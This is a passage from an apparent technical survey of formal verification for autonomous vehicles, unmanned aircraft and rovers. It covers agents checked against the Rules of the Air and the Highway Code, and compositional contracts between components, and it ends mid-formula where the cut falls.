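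*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) considers a vehicle that enters in front of a platoon without coordinating with it. Its example is a system of small electric pods on rails, where a pod joining at a junction may be travelling at a very different speed from the platoon. None of the Liverpool proofs covers this case, because in them every joining vehicle first asks the leader. The danger also comes mainly from the pods' speeds and distances, so it is more a problem for the control system than for an agent's decision-making.

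*Towards Emergency Scenarios* (2025) instead uses a scoring method for splitting and merging across several lanes. Each vehicle can move left, move right or stay in its lane, and the method scores these options by factors such as time to collision, speed and how well the platoon keeps its formation. This method can handle situations that no programmer wrote a plan for. But a high score for speed could in principle outweigh a shorter time to collision, unless a separate rule prevents it. A guarantee would require proving something about the scores, which is harder than checking that a plan has the right guard.

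Model checkers for road space have also become more general. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) presents a logic that describes both where vehicles are and how the scene changes, and tests its checkers on several driving scenarios, including a platoon with an adjustable number of vehicles. The checkers represent the road as a grid and explore runs up to a chosen length, so they can find a dangerous manoeuvre within those limits but can't rule one out beyond them.

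## Can an unmanned aircraft be proved to follow the rules of the air?

Kamali and colleagues had to write the requirements for their platoon themselves. Aviation already has a rulebook for human pilots, and from 2011 researchers at Liverpool and the Daresbury Laboratory tried using it as the specification for an agent.

Aircraft certification assumes a competent pilot. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) distinguishes an aircraft that is "safe to fly" from one that is "flown safely". If software replaces the pilot, the manufacturer must also show that the software will fly the aircraft safely. In 2010 the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) advised that an unmanned aircraft should be at least as safe as a manned one, behave equivalently, and be transparent to air traffic control and other airspace users.

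Behaving like a pilot is hard to define in general, but pilots must obey written rules. Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, therefore set out to prove that an agent's choices conform to some of those rules. They presented the result as one piece of evidence for certification that would not be enough on its own.

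### A simulated aircraft

Manufacturers wanted regulations before they invested in autonomous aircraft, while regulators wanted to examine an aircraft before they wrote regulations. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) hoped that a realistic simulation would help break this deadlock. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* describes their simulated aircraft, VEC123, named after the Virtual Engineering Centre at Daresbury.

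A Gwendolen agent called the Executive takes the pilot's place. It decides when to taxi, what to ask air traffic control and which route to follow, while a separate flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces. Ten of a mission's 11 phases are waiting on the ramp, taxiing, holding short of the runway, lining up, standing ready, taking off, cruising, approaching the destination, landing, and taxiing to the ramp there. The other phase, "emergency avoid", interrupts the cruise when another aircraft gets in the way.

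The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems: the air traffic control radio, a detect-and-avoid sensor, a source of weather and airspace notices, the fuel gauge, the navigation system, the route planner and a monitor of the aircraft's own condition. It *polls* them, requesting updates from each in turn. Although the Executive receives only the information it requests, polling prevents the subsystems from flooding it with messages. Polling also leaves the model checker with fewer states to check, because updates can't arrive at arbitrary moments.

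### Three rules and a conflict

The 2011 study used an earlier version of the Executive, with 44 plans. The UK's *Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* are about 15,000 words long. Webster and colleagues chose three rules from them that were relatively clear and didn't involve specific distances.

| Rule, in brief | Formula |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and there is a danger of collision, each turns right | □ (B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
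| Near an aerodrome (an airfield), an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise | □ (B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise → ¬B direction(right)) |
| An aircraft does not taxi without permission | □ (B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

They wanted rules that might conflict, and the head-on rule and the left-turn rule do. Suppose the aircraft is near an aerodrome and needs to change heading, nobody has told it to turn right, and another aircraft is approaching head-on. If the agent believes all this, the head-on formula requires it to believe that its direction is to the right, and the left-turn formula requires it not to believe this, so no agent can satisfy both formulas in that state.

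Neither regulation mentions the other, so the researchers had to decide which should take priority. They chose avoiding a collision, as any pilot would. In one version of the left-turn formula, written for the model checker SPIN, they added the condition that no object is approaching.

The formula printed for the Gwendolen agent has no such condition, yet AJPF verified both rules. This is possible only if the agent never has all the conflicting beliefs at once. The published plans suggest why. If the navigation system sends a message requesting a change of heading while an aircraft is approaching, the agent runs only its avoidance plan, which never adds the belief `changeHeading`.

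That avoidance plan also shows a weakness in the head-on formula. The sensor reports an approaching aircraft as `su(objAppr)`. The agent then sets its direction to the right, and only after that adds the belief `objectIsApproaching`. An agent with no avoidance plan would never add this belief, so it would satisfy the formula while flying straight at the other aircraft. The satellite proofs had a similar weakness, because some of their assumptions mentioned beliefs that the agent itself added.

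The formula can still expose an agent that starts to avoid an aircraft and then stops. To test their method, Webster and colleagues introduced such a fault by removing the priority between the two tasks, so the agent turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

### What the translation leaves out

The head-on rule applies only if there is a "danger of collision", but the formula mentions only an approaching object, so someone or something else has to judge the danger. In VEC123's simulator, a basic proximity sensor reported any aircraft within 20,000 feet (about six kilometres), whether or not it was on a collision course. Webster and colleagues describe this sensor as a placeholder. It was adequate for a test with one intruder flying straight at VEC123, but in busy airspace it would make the aircraft swerve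 to avoid traffic that posed no threat.

The left-turn rule covers any place that the commander "knows, or ought reasonably to know", is an aerodrome. The belief `nearAerodrome` can represent what the agent knows, but not what it ought to know. An agent with an out-of-date map could break the rule and still satisfy the formula.

A translation can also be too strict. One rule forbids an aircraft that has no radio contact with its destination from setting off for certain aerodromes when the forecast there is bad. In the 2014 formula, an Executive that believes these conditions hold must always believe from then on that it is waiting at the ramp, so the aircraft could never leave, even if the weather cleared an hour later.

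A pilot should sometimes break the rule to turn right when approaching another aircraft head-on. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a pilot who turned right would head into its path. In 2011 Webster and colleagues added plans that let the agent turn left in this case. This made the original head-on property false, so they replaced it with three properties, all of which AJPF verified: the agent turns right if the other aircraft intends to turn right, left if it intends to turn left, and right if its intention is unknown.

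They argue that this doesn't really conflict with the rules, because pilots are expected to interpret them. *RA2307 Issue 10*, a UK military flying regulation, contains a similar exception that a pilot turns right unless that would force the flight paths to cross. *Schedule 13 Penalties*, from UK air navigation law, lists a requirement to inform the CAA of a departure from the rules, so the law allows for some departures. But the verified agent now depends on a sensor to recognise another pilot's intention from the movement of a wing, and it will turn the wrong way if the sensor is wrong. Recognising that intention is much harder than detecting an aircraft.

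### Twenty-three properties

The larger 2014 study used 23 properties, eight from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about *airmanship*, which is what a competent pilot does whether or not a rule requires it. The left-turn rule was not among the 23, so the study did not test the conflict again.

The 23 properties are not all different formulas. Three separate rules about avoiding collisions became this one:

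□ (B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the emergency phase. This formula doesn't cover turning right, because the route planner chooses the turn and Webster and colleagues assume it chooses correctly. It also sets no deadline, although two aircraft closing at a combined 300 knots cover 20,000 feet in about 40 seconds.

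Seven of the airmanship properties concern polling. For example, the requirement to pay attention to air traffic control became:

□◇ B polled(atc)

The two symbols together mean "again and again, without end". This property shows that the Executive keeps asking for instructions, but not that it follows them. Similarly, the properties about checking fuel before each stage of the flight require only that the Executive has a belief about the fuel level, even if that belief is that the tank is nearly empty.

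The property for the detect-and-avoid sensor covers only the cruise and emergency phases, because the Executive doesn't poll that sensor at other times. Webster and colleagues call these the airborne phases, but an aircraft on approach is also airborne, and other traffic is likely there. Because the Executive doesn't check for intruders during approach, the proofs about them establish little about this part of the flight.

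### Keeping 500 feet apart

One low-flying rule forbids coming within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Webster and colleagues assumed that the same distance should apply between aircraft. Their first formula required the Executive to enter the emergency phase after a warning from the sensor. Proving this formula can't show that the aircraft stays 500 feet away, because AJPF's usual artificial world contains messages but no distances.

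They therefore built a world with some physics in it. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, describe the first version. A Java program kept track of each aircraft's position, speed and heading, at a constant altitude. The intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft and never turned. The program added the belief `separationUnsafe` exactly when the distance fell below 500 feet, and AJPF checked that this never happened:

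□ ¬B separationUnsafe

In this model the agent's belief about danger is always accurate, so the absence of that belief is enough to show that the aircraft is safe. Usually it would be only weak evidence of safety, as with the car whose radar has failed.

With the sensor's range fixed, only one run was possible, so the researchers used AJPF to check the property at every range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps. It held each time. They also compared the model with a much more detailed flight simulator.

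| Where the encounter took place | Sensor range | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| First model, instant turns | 16,700 feet | 944 feet |
| First model, instant turns | 20,000 feet | 1,129 feet |
| Flight simulator | 20,000 feet | 820 feet |
| Revised model, gradual turns | 20,000 feet | 929 feet |

The first model overestimated the distance by 309 feet, partly because its aircraft changed heading instantly. The researchers measured a turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second in the simulator and added it to the model. This reduced the error to 109 feet, and the property still held for every sensor range.

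The simulated aircraft still pass closer together than the model predicts, so the remaining error is in the dangerous direction. The margin is probably large enough to absorb it. If the first model also overestimated the separation by 309 feet at the shortest range, the aircraft would still have passed about 635 feet apart.

This check covers far fewer situations than the usual kind. A random world can produce an intruder report at any opportunity, but the physical model gives the Executive only the reports that one encounter produces. Webster and colleagues acknowledge this loss of generality and recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. They also suggest varying the intruder's speed, heading and starting point, which would take longer to check. The result is closer to a thousand carefully monitored tests than to a proof that the aircraft always keeps its distance.

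### A fuel reading that never went away

Some of the properties failed at first. Webster and colleagues describe one failure in detail, and it is the only property for which they give the number of states and the time:

□ (B fuel(level,L,N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level,L,N))

Whenever the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it eventually deletes that belief. If it kept an old reading, it could later have two readings at once and approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel.

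AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The researchers ran the check again in a mode that prints the agent's beliefs at every step. When the violation occurred, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh, in Shetland, and was waiting at the ramp, but the Executive still had a belief that the aircraft had 200 litres of fuel.

They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but these deleted their reading correctly. They then searched the rest of the program and found that the Executive received a fuel reading at three points in a mission but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion was at the start, when the aircraft was preparing to taxi, so they added `-fuel(level,F,N)` to the plan that runs then. The corrected agent passed after 365 states, in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds.

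Simulated flights had not revealed the fault, because the aircraft always carried enough fuel for its mission. It would have mattered only if fuel was short and the Executive happened to use the wrong reading. The property doesn't completely rule out that danger, because an agent could hold two readings for a while and then delete both.

### Checking a simpler model

In 2011 Webster and colleagues also checked the three rules with SPIN. They modelled the aircraft in PROMELA, SPIN's input language, with separate processes for the Executive, the sensor, the navigation system and air traffic control. SPIN verified each rule in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes or hours to verify the Gwendolen version.

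The PROMELA model only reacted to messages. Webster and colleagues found PROMELA poorly suited to more advanced behaviour, such as reasoning about another pilot's intentions, because a programmer would have to build beliefs and goals out of ordinary variables.

A longer report on the same work, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011), adds a version for the probabilistic checker PRISM. The researchers gave the aircraft a sensor that detects an approaching object 95% of the time. PRISM calculated that the aircraft would respond correctly throughout only 87% of runs. This is below 95% because a run can contain several encounters, and a single miss breaks the rule. With three encounters, for example, the chance of detecting all of them is 0.95³, or about 86%.

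Regulators need numbers like these. According to Patchett and colleagues, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even a perfect Executive can't meet that target if the sensor misses one aircraft in twenty.

NASA researchers have since used SPIN on a more realistic system, ICAROUS, a prototype software architecture for unmanned aircraft. Its Cognition module makes the high-level decisions. Each task, such as taking off or landing, has a priority and a condition that triggers it, and Cognition runs the active task with the highest priority. But the task that should start the planned route after take-off never ran, and the developers had added code to start it manually.

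Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, modelled Cognition and two other components to find out why. They found that nothing in the software recorded that the aircraft was in flight, so the trigger stayed false. After they corrected this in the model, the task ran repeatedly, sending the same flight plan each time. After a further correction it ran once, but the landing task then took over without letting it shut down properly. The fourth version of the model satisfied all the properties they wrote about this behaviour.

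They made the same changes in an experimental copy of the real code, which passed 43 of its 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved the module that monitors other aircraft, which they had left out of the model but plan to add. The omission illustrates the risk of writing a model by hand.

The ICAROUS properties concern the order of events, not the rules of the air. For example, they require the aircraft to set its flight plan exactly once and not to record a landing before it reaches the end of its route. ICAROUS began with formal proofs of the geometric algorithms for avoiding traffic and staying out of forbidden areas, whereas the Liverpool researchers started with the decisions and assumed that the geometry was right. A real aircraft would need both kinds of proof, and if it taxied by camera, it would also need evidence about the neural network interpreting the images.

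### The rules today

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) now sets common rules for the EU, and the UK kept them in its own law when it left. The head-on rule in the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* is almost unchanged. The left-turn rule, in the CAA's *SERA.3225 Operation on and in the vicinity of an aerodrome*, is narrower and applies only when an aircraft is approaching to land or has just taken off. An aircraft passing an aerodrome can therefore turn right to avoid a collision without breaking the left-turn rule. The two rules still conflict for an aircraft on approach, the phase in which VEC123 doesn't poll its detect-and-avoid sensor.

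Whether these rules apply to a drone depends on how risky its operation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which the UK retained in amended form, divides operations into three categories. "Open" operations need no prior authorisation, "specific" ones usually need it, and "certified" ones need a certified aircraft and operator. The CAA's *Article 7 Rules and procedures for the operation of UAS* makes both specific and certified operations subject to the "applicable" requirements in the common rules of the air.

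The CAA's *AMC1 Article 7(2) Rules and Procedures for the Operation of UAS*, a table adopted in December 2022, lists the rules that apply to specific operations. None of these operations may involve flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard. The right-of-way rules, including the head-on rule, apply only "as required", for example on some flights beyond the operator's sight. A proof about the head-on rule is therefore most relevant to larger aircraft in shared airspace, the kind that VEC123 was meant to represent.

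There appears to be no public case of a regulator accepting a proof about an agent's decisions as evidence for certifying an unmanned aircraft. DO-178C, the main guidance on airborne software, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011, so regulators do not reject such methods in principle. But Webster and colleagues note that AJPF would first have to go through "tool qualification", a rigorous assessment of whether its results are reliable. Patchett and colleagues think an unmanned aircraft is unlikely ever to be certified on evidence from simulations alone. They see simulations mainly as a way to find out where to concentrate real flight tests.

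Regulators have also needed such proofs less than the researchers expected, because a human usually remains responsible. In 2011 the International Civil Aviation Organization described a remote pilot as essential for unmanned aircraft flying near other civil traffic. Webster and colleagues assumed that a remote pilot could always override the Executive. But if the radio link fails, nobody can override it, and even an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft has to make its own decisions until the link returns.

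## Can road traffic rules be written so that a machine can be checked against them?

The main body of Britain's Highway Code consists of 307 numbered rules written for people. Like the Rules of the Air, it gives engineers a ready-made specification. According to its *Introduction*, anyone who disobeys a rule containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT" commits a criminal offence. Breaking a rule with "should" or "do not" is not in itself an offence, but a court may use it as evidence of liability.

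### One junction rule, from English to a proof

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, built a Gwendolen agent to follow rules 170 to 172, which cover entering a junction, stop signs and give-way signs. Under rule 170, as then worded in The Highway Code's *Using the road*, drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians who have started to cross it, and should not cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely.

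Alves and colleagues first wrote the rule in temporal logic. With the names shortened, the formula is:

□ ((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter))

`U` means "until". Its left side must stay true until its right side becomes true, which must eventually happen. So whenever the car is watching while nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap, the gap must stay open and nobody may start to cross until the car enters the junction.

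Rule 170 requires something different. If a pedestrian steps out before the car moves, the formula is false even if the car waits. If there is no gap, the condition before the arrow is false, so the formula allows the car to drive straight into traffic. The English rule is a prohibition, and a closer translation would be:

□ (enter → (gap ∧ ¬cross))

The printed formula for rule 172 has an "and" where it should have an arrow, so it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment. Neither mistake affects the later results, because the researchers used these formulas only as a guide and wrote separate properties for the model checkers.

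The next step was the agent's program. When the agent learns that nobody is in the square it is watching, one plan makes it check for a gap. If there is a gap, it uses this plan:

```
+safe_gap(S,T) : { B no_road_user(S,T) } <- enter;
```

`S` and `T` are the coordinates of the square. The agent enters the junction when it receives the belief `safe_gap`, as long as it believes no road user is there. Another plan makes it check again if there is no gap.

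AJPF verified 12 properties of this program. Without the coordinates, and with a missing bracket restored to fit the written description, the last one is:

□ (D enter → ((B safe_gap ∨ B new_safe_gap) ∧ B no_road_user))

The agent enters the junction only if it believes that there is a safe gap, which it may find only on checking again, and that no road user is in the way. This restates the prohibition in rule 170 in terms of the agent's beliefs. Each verification run took 6 to 10 seconds and covered 703 states. The artificial world supplied signs, road users and gaps at random, but only for one layout, with one road user in the car's way and two elsewhere.

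Some of the other properties prove very little. Two of them are meant to show that the agent applies the right rules at each kind of sign. One, again shortened, is:

(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □ G enter_rules170_171

This formula has no □ at the front, so it is evaluated only at the first moment of a run. At that moment the agent does not yet believe it has stopped, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later.

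Under Rule 171, a driver "MUST" stop behind the line at a stop sign. When the agent perceives the sign, its plan adds the belief `stopped` but includes no separate action to halt the car. Alves and colleagues left driving behaviour out of their model, so the action of approaching the junction may be meant to include stopping. Even so, AJPF could check only the agent's own record that it had stopped, which was also a weakness of the satellite proofs.

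Alves and colleagues also modelled the junction in Uppaal and verified 18 properties. The Code sets no time limits for these actions, so they chose some, such as one to five time units for waiting. They conclude that the limits are reasonable enough to recommend for a machine-readable highway code, but the check shows only that the model keeps to the limits they built into it.

### Who decides that a gap is safe?

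In the agent's artificial world, a random choice decides whether a gap is safe. This is the right way to check the agent, because AJPF then covers both answers, but it leaves out the judgement that human drivers find difficult. *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, an earlier paper by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, used the same term for any situation where a car must take extra care, including crossing a box junction and waiting in a lane to turn. A single yes-or-no belief therefore represents much of what a driving examiner looks for.

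Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, gave the term some content. They used a logic for describing road space from *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), which had formalised three of the Code's 14 junction rules. A safe gap for car A is:

sg(A) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_A

This is a free stretch of road whose length, ℓ, is at least size_A. The model does not fix a value for size_A because it depends on such things as the road surface, the weather and the brakes. It should also depend on the speed of other traffic. If a car needs five seconds to clear a junction, a vehicle approaching at 30 miles per hour must be at least 67 metres away, and one at 60 miles per hour at least 134 metres away. A separate condition in the model rules out potential collisions, but someone would still have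 to decide how to predict a collision.

Alves and Schwammberger drew a timed automaton for each of rules 170 and 171, using formulas like this one as the conditions for moving between states. Their "digital highway code" formalises only these two rules. They planned to check the automata in Uppaal but had not yet proved or simulated anything.

Under rule H3 of the Code, which sets a more measurable test, drivers should not turn at a junction if this would make a cyclist going straight ahead stop or swerve. A recording can show whether the cyclist had to do either, but the car has to predict it before turning, so engineers would still need to choose how certain the prediction must be.

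The rules also change. The Highway Code's *Updates* lists an amendment to rule 170 on 29 January 2022, under which drivers should also give way to pedestrians *waiting* to cross. The 2021 agent was built for the older rule. Adding a plan and rerunning AJPF would be quick, but making the abstraction layer distinguish someone waiting to cross from someone waiting for a bus would be harder.

### An adviser for the whole Code

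Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, covered far more of the Highway Code with a program that gives advice and leaves the decisions to the car. They analysed all 307 rules by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. Some of the Code's rules needed several Prolog rules. Others, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility, don't apply to an autonomous car.

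The program is called RoTRA, short for Rules of the Road Advisor. Each of its rules has a name, a context, a list of beliefs, a list of intentions and a list of labelled actions. Here is the first half of rule 226, on driving in fog:

```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

The car sends RoTRA its context, beliefs and intentions. A rule applies if its context matches the car's and the car has sent every belief and intention the rule lists. RoTRA returns the actions from all the rules that apply. For example, a car that has left a foggy area with its fog lights on must switch them off and meet three standing duties: to be considerate, to drive with care and attention, and not to drive dangerously. A sample query took about a thousandth of a second.

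This method depends on complete reports. The rule for switching fog lights off requires the belief `visibilityClear`. If the car reports neither clear nor seriously reduced visibility, it gets no advice about fog lights. An agent that treats the absence of a "must" as permission would have the same problem as the car whose radar has failed.

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simple simulator with three scenarios: a traffic light, an overtaking manoeuvre and a right turn. A "reactive" car followed all the advice, while a "morally bankrupt" car followed only the actions labelled "must". Both obeyed the traffic light. The morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

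They would fail this car in a driving test but call its driving technically legal. This is doubtful, since RoTRA labels careful and considerate driving as a "must". The car broke those duties because its program could not work out what they required. Only the more specific "should" rules showed what the vague "musts" meant.

None of this proves that a car obeys the Code. Collenette and colleagues suggest using AJPF to prove that an agent never ignores a "must", but they did not carry out the proof. Even with that proof, the car would obey the law only if the 313 rules accurately represented the Code and the car's beliefs were true.

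They kept the Code's duplicate rules so that the program would be easy to compare with it. Rules 226 and 236, for example, both require drivers to switch off fog lights when visibility improves. Alves and colleagues would prefer to merge overlapping rules, such as 175 and 176 on traffic lights, because an agent needs consistent instructions. Merged rules are simpler to program, but a lawyer can no longer match each line of the program to a line of the Code.

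### Exceptions and emergencies

Many rules have exceptions that depend on judgement. Under rule 175, a driver may pass an amber light if the car is so close to the stop line that stopping might cause a collision. Alves and Schwammberger also note that a machine needs a fallback for a broken traffic light or a sign covered in graffiti, or it could wait forever. The Code has a fallback for the traffic light in rule 176, under which drivers treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care.

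RoTRA handles emergencies through the context, which is either "standard" or "emergency". A car receives only the rules whose context matches the one it reports, so reporting an emergency removes almost all of the ordinary rules at once. Because the car decides which context to report, a proof that it never ignores a "must" would mean little without another proof about when it may declare an emergency.

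Other researchers keep the rule in force and decide afterwards whether to excuse a violation. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into Prolog. They simulated cars, ambulances and pedestrians on three roads with two junctions. Monitors, which stand in for cameras or police, record a potential violation when a vehicle fails to stop at a red light. A validator then checks whether the rules permitted that vehicle to go. An ordinary car's violation is punishable, but an ambulance's is "mitigated" and carries no penalty.

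This resembles the way police and courts work, and it leaves a record of every breach, including lawful ones. Its weakness is that the vehicles and the validator use the same permission rules. If a mistake in those rules allowed ordinary cars through red lights, the cars would drive through, the monitors would record the breaches, and the validator would classify them as lawful. Sartor and colleagues tested the system only in simulation and assumed that the sensors were always right.

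### A pedestrian at a box junction

The 2022 amendment to rule 170 created a conflict that a reader noticed at once. Commenting on *Changes to the Highway Code* (2022), a post by DVSA, the agency that runs driving tests, the reader asked whether drivers who turn right from a yellow box and have to wait there for a pedestrian could be fined.

Under rule 174 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a driver must not enter a box junction until the exit is clear, except when turning right and held up only by oncoming traffic or by other vehicles waiting to turn right. Under rule 170, the driver should give way to a pedestrian waiting to cross the exit road. Suppose a car enters the box under this exception, and by the time the oncoming traffic clears, a pedestrian is waiting to cross. If the car gives way, it stays in the box for a reason the exception does not cover.

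The agency replied that whether it was safe to give way would depend on the circumstances. A human driver can act on that answer, but a programmer needs a more definite one. None of the four projects published a result for this case, but their methods suggest what would happen.

| System | Likely treatment of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues' agent | It has no rule about boxes, so it would wait if its abstraction layer reported the pedestrian as a road user. |
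| RoTRA, with both current rules | It would return both pieces of advice and leave the choice to the car. |
| Alves and Schwammberger's timed automata | Uppaal could find the clash by running both rules together, and the designers would then set a priority for that situation. |
| Sartor and colleagues' simulation | A monitor could record the stop, and the validator would excuse it if someone had written a permission for it. |

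Always putting a "must" ahead of a conflicting "should" would be dangerous here, although Collenette and colleagues think the choice is straightforward when only one of the two rules is a "must". The rule about the box is a "must", while giving way is only a "should", even to a pedestrian who has already stepped into the road. A car following that policy would drive at the pedestrian to clear the box.

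The standing duty to drive with care calls for the opposite, so the real conflict is between two "musts". RoTRA does not check for such conflicts, though its designers think the small number of "musts" would make a check practical. The check would have to come before any proof about the agent, because no agent can obey two contradictory "musts".

Priorities work better when one rule is clearly an exception to another. Alves and Schwammberger's example is a green arrow that permits a turn while the main light is red. Bhuiyan and colleagues expressed Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic designed to distinguish obligation from permission and to let one rule override another. The temporal logic used for the junction agent has no symbol for "may", so in their earlier paper Alves and colleagues wrote "may enter" as ◇ enter, which means that the car *will* eventually enter.

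### Checking the drive itself

Temporal logic can also describe a vehicle's movements directly. According to Alves and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues formalised part of the German overtaking rules in 2017, used Isabelle/HOL to prove five theorems about safe distance, and monitored whether a vehicle obeyed a formalised rule. Pek and colleagues turned an international rule on safe distances into equations and applied them to lane changes recorded on a US highway.

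Such checks need measured positions and speeds, but no access to the program that chose them, so they work equally well for a human driver, a rational agent or a neural network. They can also reject a planned path before the car moves, if the predictions about other traffic are good enough. They can't show why the vehicle chose that path.

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) propose combining proofs with checks on recorded simulations. In their example, a car turns left into a side road. As the car crosses the end of that road, the checks test whether a pedestrian is immediately in front, whether the car signalled early enough, and whether it stayed behind any cyclist. A single recording can show whether the car obeyed all these rules together, while a proof usually covers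 one rule at a time. They list the clause about a large enough gap as objectively checkable, but none of the example checks tests it.

People wrote all of these formalisations by hand. Sartor and colleagues hope to automate part of the work, with human experts checking the results. Language models can already write very long computer-checked proofs, so they should easily be able to draft a formula for a junction rule. Checking that the formula means the same as the English rule is harder, and a proof checker can't do it.

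A safeguard would be to test each formula on short scenarios with agreed answers. For example, a car that enters a junction when there is no gap should break rule 170. The formula that Alves and colleagues printed would have failed this test.

### What the law asks

The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, examined the idea of a digital highway code in a consultation on automated vehicles that began in 2018. In its summary of the responses, quoted by Alves and colleagues, the Commission concluded that making developers prescribe a vehicle's behaviour in advance for every scenario was neither desirable nor realistic. It proposed a forum to consider how the rules should apply to automated vehicles, including what to do about phrases such as "extra care" and "safe gap".

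To be authorised as self-driving under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act does not require proof that the vehicle will obey every rule either. The Act also requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

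A proof could support an application under this test by showing that the agent never chooses to enter a junction unless it believes there is a safe gap. The risk of an infraction also depends on how often that belief is wrong, which the proof doesn't measure. The Act doesn't remove the vagueness either, since someone still has to decide how large a gap a careful and competent driver would wait for.

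## How are proofs about separate parts combined?

The gap a careful driver leaves behind the car ahead depends on speed, brakes and reaction time. AJPF can't analyse any of these, so engineers have to combine its proof about the agent with results from other tools.

No single tool suits a whole robot. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveyed dozens of combinations of logic and software. Researchers had used a logic of differential equations for surgical robots, a probabilistic model checker for swarms and a graphical notation called Petri nets for robot football.

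Verifying even one component can require two tools. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* describes an earlier project in which a model checker could not verify a rover's route planner on grids larger than four by four squares. The researchers then used Event-B, a proof-based method, which covered grids of any size, but they had to replace the planner's design with a simpler model.

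Engineers usually connect such results with a *contract*, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They check each component against its contract by whatever method suits it, then show that each assumption follows from the guarantees of the components that supply the inputs. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and the satellite proofs used it when they assumed successful routes.

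### Four tools on a Mars rover

A team on Earth makes most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and a radio message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a simulation of the rover so that it could make its own decisions. The simulated rover patrols three waypoints. It should skip any with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

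| Part | Tool | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | After sending the rover to a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there |
| The link between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready; conditions count as "fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5 |
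| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Each command starts on the right module and eventually gets a result |
| The running simulation | Runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the rule for "fine" holds |

These results don't yet combine into a proof about the rover. For example, the AJPF property depends on the rover arriving, but FDR4 showed only that a command gets a result, which could be a report of failure. Cardoso and colleagues left linking the results for future work.

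### Contracts for an inspection rover

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, first published in 2022 and revised in August 2026, gives rules for making these links. Its main example is a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The rover's software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs called *nodes* exchange messages. The researchers reduced the software to four nodes and wrote each contract in first-order logic, which can express "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃).

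| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival exactly when the agent has sent the rover to a place and the estimate matches that place | 47 simulated runs |
| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | When told to inspect a waypoint, it marks the waypoint as inspected and labels the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to 250) or red (250 or more) | A proof by hand |
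| Agent | The label is green, orange or red | It inspects each new waypoint, then moves on if the label is green and otherwise returns to the exit | AJPF |

The simplest rule joins two nodes in a row. A is a node's assumption, G its guarantee, i its inputs and o its outputs. If, for all values of the inputs and outputs,

- A₁(i₁) → ◇G₁(o₁)
- A₂(i₂) → ◇G₂(o₂)
- o₁ = i₂
- G₁(o₁) → A₂(i₂)

then

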